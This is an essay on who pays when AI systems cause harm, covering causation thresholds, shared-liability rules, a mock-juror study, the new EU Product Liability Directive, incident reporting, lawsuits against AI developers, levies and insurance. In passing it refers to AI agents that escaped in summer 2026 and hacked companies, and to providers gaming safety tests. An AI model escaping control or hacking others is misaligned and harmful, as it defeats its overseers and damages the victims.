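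Carelessness may be easier to prove than causation, because following usual industry practice is no excuse. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) mention a 1932 American case in which the court found a breach of the duty of care over a tugboat without a working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly had none. By the same reasoning, an AI provider couldn't defend weak safeguards by pointing to a rival's. It could still win by showing that the harm would have happened anyway.

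### Between 1.9 and 2.1 times the risk

A patient has good evidence about her own case if her chat history shows that a model called two medicines safe an hour before she took them. Claimants who have only statistics usually need to show that exposure more than doubled the rate of the harm. An American appeals court applied this rule in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a case about birth defects and the morning-sickness drug Bendectin. Other courts accept a smaller increase if claimants have further evidence.

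Under this rule, a small difference in risk can decide whether the provider pays everyone or no one. If 1,000 users of a chatbot develop the same illness and the chatbot makes that illness 1.9 times as common, it caused about 474 of the cases. The chance that it caused any one person's illness is only 47 per cent, so the provider pays nothing. If it makes the illness 2.1 times as common, it caused about 524 cases, the chance is 52 per cent, and the provider pays all 1,000 people. The depressed chatbot users in the earlier example, at 3.8 per cent, would fall far below the threshold.

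Some courts and legislatures have relaxed the test. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), Britain's highest court ruled on workers who had developed mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, after exposure at several firms. They could sue any employer that had materially increased their risk, because nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused the cancer. Hilbert cites a programme that compensates people exposed to radiation if the exposure is as likely as not to have caused their harm. Doctors had decades of evidence that asbestos and radiation cause cancer, but researchers have nothing comparable on chatbots and depression.

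### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the results. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The software had errors, the manufacturer had left out the physical safety locks used on earlier machines, and operators had become used to ignoring obscure error messages.

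Nissenbaum worried that when many people each contribute a little to a harm, nobody feels obliged to answer for all of it. She also objected that people accept software bugs as inevitable and that companies claim ownership of programs while disclaiming responsibility for them. One remedy she proposed was strict liability, under which a company pays for harm from a defective product even if the company was careful.

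General-purpose AI involves even more contributors, and courts have begun to look beyond the company whose name is on the product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an American case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, Google remained a defendant although it hadn't deployed the chatbot. According to Hilbert, the plaintiff claimed that Google had contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. Remaining a defendant doesn't make Google liable, and the court would still have to decide how much of the harm Google was responsible for.

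### Three providers and a bill for €100 million

Suppose three providers hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market for medical chatbots. All three models wrongly tell people that two medicines are safe together, and 1,000 people suffer injuries costing €100,000 each. The chatbots don't show whose model they use, and nobody kept the logs. If market share is the only evidence, the chance that the largest provider caused any particular injury is 50 per cent. That isn't more likely than not, so none of the injured people gets compensation. If the largest provider had 51 per cent, it might have to pay for all 1,000 injuries.

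| Rule | What claimants need to show | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | This provider's model probably caused this injury | Nobody |
| Joint and several liability | Each defendant is responsible for the same harm | Any one of them may have to pay €100 million, then recover what it can from the others |
| Market-share liability | The product was interchangeable and its maker is impossible to identify | A pays €50 million, B €30 million and C €20 million |
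| Superfund model | Each company contributed to the contamination of a site | Any contributor may owe the whole clean-up cost, unless it can prove a smaller share |
| Nuclear channelling | The harm came from a particular operator's plant | That operator alone, often up to a cap |

Joint and several liability, which lets victims recover the whole loss from any one of those responsible, suits a harm with several proven causes, such as a bank that fails because three chatbots spread the same rumour. If the companies behind the chatbots, A, B and C, were responsible for 50%, 30% and 20% of a €100 million loss and C paid all of it, C could claim €50 million from A and €30 million from B. If A were bankrupt, B and C would normally divide its share in proportion to their own, so C would end up paying €40 million. This protects the victims from A's bankruptcy but can be very hard on a small company.

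The medical chatbots don't fit this rule, because only one model injured each person. California's highest court faced a similar problem in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), where two hunters fired carelessly and one of them hit a third man in the eye. Nobody could tell whose shot it was, so the court made each hunter prove that it wasn't his. The same approach could work against three careless providers if all of them were in court. It would fail if the harmful answer might also have come from one of a thousand downloaded copies.

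The California court went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made it, and she couldn't identify which one had made her mother's supply. The court allowed her to sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share of sales unless it could prove that it hadn't made the drug her mother took.

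This worked for DES because the companies sold the same drug from the same formula. AI models differ, and a single provider changes its model many times a year. If B's model gave the wrong answer a tenth as often as the others, it would have caused only about 4 per cent of the injuries, but B would still pay 30 per cent. The relevant market is also hard to define. A provider's model may be popular with programmers but rarely answer medical questions, while a downloadable model may have millions of users and no sales. B could escape liability by producing logs showing that its model did not cause the injury, which would give careful providers a reason to keep logs and careless providers a reason not to.

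Superfund is a 1980 American law on cleaning up hazardous waste. A company that sent waste to a polluted site can be liable even if it was careful, and the government doesn't have to prove whose barrel leaked. Hilbert suggests Superfund as a model for AI and describes each contributor as liable for its share. But courts generally hold a contributor liable for the whole clean-up unless it shows a reasonable basis for dividing the cost.

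The approach might suit a contaminated medical database, because the government could correct the errors and bill any provider whose model had added some of them. But the law doesn't compensate people for injuries, so it would do nothing for the 1,000 patients. A loss of trust in elections also leaves no site to clean up.

Nuclear law usually makes a plant's operator solely liable for an accident, even if a supplier was at fault. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for developers of the most advanced models. A developer would be liable without fault, up to a cap, for events that caused or could easily have caused a catastrophe. Kierans and colleagues add that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by outsiders if their own security was inadequate. Under a similar rule, an AI provider whose inadequate security let someone steal a dangerous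 model could be responsible for what the thief did with it.

Channelling liability to the provider would have suited the escaped agents of summer 2026, since everyone knew whose models they were. It settles disputes between a provider, its suppliers and its customers, but it doesn't help a patient who can't tell whether A's model or B's caused the harm. It also gives a hospital less reason to use a model carefully, because the provider also pays for the hospital's mistakes.

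### When jurors blame the machine

Rules for dividing fault assume that everyone at fault can pay, but people sometimes blame the AI system itself, which can't. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied whom jurors blame instead when they can't blame a machine. In their experiment, reported in November, 199 Americans acted as mock jurors. Each read about two of four accidents, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data.

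Jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the system's user and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Finally, jurors learned how the law turns fault into compensation and could revise their answers while a calculator showed who would pay.

About 36 per cent of jurors blamed the AI system in at least one case. In 71 of the 97 answers that blamed it (73 per cent), some of the system's share of the blame later went to the victim or the user instead of the company. That figure includes people who only scaled up everyone's share. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues found that blame had shifted away from the company in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent).

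One juror first gave 15 per cent of the fault to the AI system and 10 per cent to the victim. The table shows how a victim who had lost $100,000 would fare under that juror's second answer, and how they would fare if the AI's whole share went to the company.

| | Company takes the AI's share | Juror's second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fault of victim, company and user | 10%, 55%, 35% | 25%, 30%, 45% |
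| Victim's compensation if everyone can pay | $90,000 | $75,000 |
| If the user has no money and each pays only its own share | $55,000 | $30,000 |
| If the user has no money and liability is joint and several | $90,000 | $75,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. A 2026 Colorado law does nearly the opposite for some discrimination cases, dividing fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. Joint and several liability would help when blame moves to a user who can't pay. It wouldn't restore the money a victim loses by being blamed directly, and in 23 of the 97 answers the blame moved only to the victim.

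The researchers also checked whether jurors would invent fault to get a victim paid. Jurors who had learned a rule with an all-or-nothing threshold crossed that threshold in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had learned ordinary proportional rules. Across all the rules, the share of answers on the side that favoured the victim rose by 3.9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). For joint and several liability alone, the estimated rise was 0.6 points (−6.4 to 7.5).

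That is mildly reassuring about the proposal. The evidence on shifting blame is weaker, because the study had no control group that answered twice without hearing that the AI couldn't be at fault, and some people may have changed their answers anyway. Real jurors also discuss a case before deciding. And the study treated the developer and the deployer as one company, so it didn't test how jurors would divide fault along a longer value chain.

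### What the new European rules cover

The European Union is about to apply strict liability to software, roughly as Nissenbaum recommended. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software, including AI systems, as a product. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Injured people won't have to prove that a company was careless, but as Chambers' *Defective by Design* points out, they must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

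The Directive makes those things easier to prove. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Taylor Wessing's *Product Liability Directive* explains that if the company doesn't comply, the court can presume a defect. If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused it. In technically complex cases, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both if proving them would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

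This removes some of the difficulty of tracing harm along the value chain. A patient can sue the company that sold the chatbot under its own name without knowing whose model it used. If the model was defective, its provider can be liable too, as the maker of a component. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can collect full compensation from either one.

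Wrong medical advice may still be a difficult case. An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new Directive's explanatory notes likewise state that information is not a product. The provider of the faulty medical update might argue that its answer was only information, while a patient would reply that the software that produced it was defective. The patient seems to have the better argument, since one fault in the software produced the same error for everyone, but no court has yet decided the point under the new rules.

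The Directive is much less useful for the harms that make a risk systemic. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves, and companies can't claim at all. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that a business that sells an AI agent will be liable for injuries to people, but that the Directive doesn't cover money the agent loses. It also reports that JPMorgan leaves such losses to the customer.

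A customer whose savings disappear in a bank run that chatbots started would therefore need another legal basis for a claim. A voter in a manipulated election would have no claim under the Directive. Depression could qualify as psychological harm, but a 3.8 per cent chance that the chatbot caused it isn't "likely", so even the more generous presumption wouldn't help the claimant.

### Twenty-seven national laws

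An EU directive has to become national law before people can use it against a private company. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress.

Several countries have acted since. Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill in November that would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline. Januschewsky (2026) wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government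 had still not introduced a bill in parliament. Someone injured there in mid-December may have to rely on the old law.

The national laws will differ even when they are all in place. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier for claimants to use. Countries may also decide whether a company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect when it released the product. Germany keeps this defence and Finland doesn't. This choice could matter a lot for AI, because providers often learn what a model can do only after releasing it.

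The new rules also apply only to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. A chatbot on sale since 2025 stays under the old rules, although a later update that changes it substantially could bring it under the new ones.

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove carelessness. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament was divided over reviving it in October. Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted a new law to cover testing and development too. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

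The AI Act imposes many duties, so Kokalari has a point about those, but it lets regulators fine a provider without giving injured people a right to compensation. The companies that the escaped agents hacked couldn't use the new Product Liability Directive either, because it protects only individuals. They would have to rely on national law and whatever evidence they could get about another company's internal tests. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also connects the renewed calls for liability rules with harm that occurs before a product is on sale.

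### Reporting a suspicion

The Code of Practice requires providers to report a serious incident on reasonable suspicion, so a regulator doesn't have to wait for proof. In Zacherl's edition, the first report may have gaps, as long as the provider records what it doesn't yet know. Providers must also check sources beyond their own logs, such as police reports, news, social media and incident databases, and make it easy for users and other companies to report problems.

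A lower threshold is useful because weak evidence about many cases can add up. If A, B and C reported 40, 24 and 16 deaths, and each death had a 25 per cent chance of being due to a model, none of the 80 families could prove its case on that evidence. But the AI Office could estimate that models had caused about 20 of the deaths and start looking for what the cases had in common. A single provider that had only its own reports might miss the pattern.

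Companies may hesitate to report a suspicion that could later help someone sue them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's position that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether this will hold in practice. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* criticises the Code for leaving the reporting criteria open. One provider might treat a 10 per cent chance as reasonable grounds to report and another might wait for 40 per cent, so the provider with more reports could easily be the more careful one.

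### Two lawsuits in the autumn of 2026

On 14 October, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, as Florida did in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

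On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models and are not asking for compensation. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity.

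Attribution is easier for the states because they are suing one company over one product. A claim that OpenAI misled the public depends largely on what the company told people and what it knew, so the states may be able to win that claim without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular suicide. Causation will matter much more if they seek money for the harm itself.

The nonprofits avoid the question of who caused past harm by asking the court to prevent future harm. But California's Unfair Competition Law normally requires private claimants to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The state's highest court held in 2023 that an organisation's spending to respond to the practice can count, which may help the nonprofits. They would still have to persuade a judge that it is unfair to build a model before anyone knows what it can do. An order against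 five companies would also leave every other developer free to continue. The companies' warnings suggest that they take the danger seriously, but are weak evidence that stopping these five would remove it.

### Paying without proof

A levy, an insurance pool or a stress test can work without anyone proving which model caused a harm. The United States taxes each vaccine dose to pay for a compensation fund. Hilbert reports that roughly 60 per cent of the fund's awards come from settlements in which the government does not conclude that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar levy on AI providers could compensate the 1,000 patients. For harms without identifiable victims, the levy could pay for prevention, such as better security at small hospitals.

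The usual objection is that sharing the cost weakens each provider's reason to be careful. If A, B and C pay for all harm according to market share, C pays for only 20 per cent of the harm its own model causes, so it would gain by spending up to 20 cents to prevent a euro of that harm. The limit would be 30 cents for B and 50 cents for A. If each paid for exactly the harm it caused, the limit would be a euro for all three. Market-share liability has the same weakness.

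This is a strong argument against replacing claims that people can prove, but a much weaker one for harm that nobody can trace. A provider that expects never to pay for such harm has no financial reason to prevent it, so 20 cents is better than nothing. A regulator could also charge riskier providers more, as car insurers do with drivers. The regulator would need evidence that a model was more dangerous on average, such as test results or incident reports, but not proof that it had caused a particular injury. Providers would then have an incentive to do well on the tests, which isn't always the same as being safe.

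Insurance could give developers a stronger incentive to prevent the largest harms. A company that would go bankrupt at €10 billion has little more financial reason to prevent a €100 billion disaster than a €10 billion one. Trout argues that compulsory insurance would make developers pay for some of that risk in advance. It would also help counter the tendency of the most optimistic developers to take the biggest risks. Trout accepts that liability needs a cap to keep premiums affordable, but would set it well above what a developer could pay by itself.

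The American nuclear industry offers some evidence that sharing risk doesn't have to make companies careless. Insurers inspect the plants, and the operators set up their own body to do the same. Trout describes how, when safety warnings were ignored, this body once took them to a power company's board and the regulator, and two senior executives were dismissed as a result. Operators had good reason to watch one another, because an accident at one plant could damage public trust in all of them.

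AI insurers would have a harder job than nuclear insurers. Nuclear plants change slowly and stay in one place, whereas an AI provider may replace its model within months. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, so they would have to rely on theoretical models of what might go wrong. Trout acknowledges that insurers' usual methods don't fully remove the incentive problem and that insurance can't replace regulation.

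Stress tests avoid the question of blame. In 2009, American regulators tested whether the 19 largest bank groups could survive a deeper recession, and found that ten needed more capital. It didn't matter who might cause the recession. Regulators could ask AI providers what would happen if a rival went offline. If A went offline, B and C would have to serve twice as many people as usual, whether the cause was a cyberattack, a bad update or a court order.
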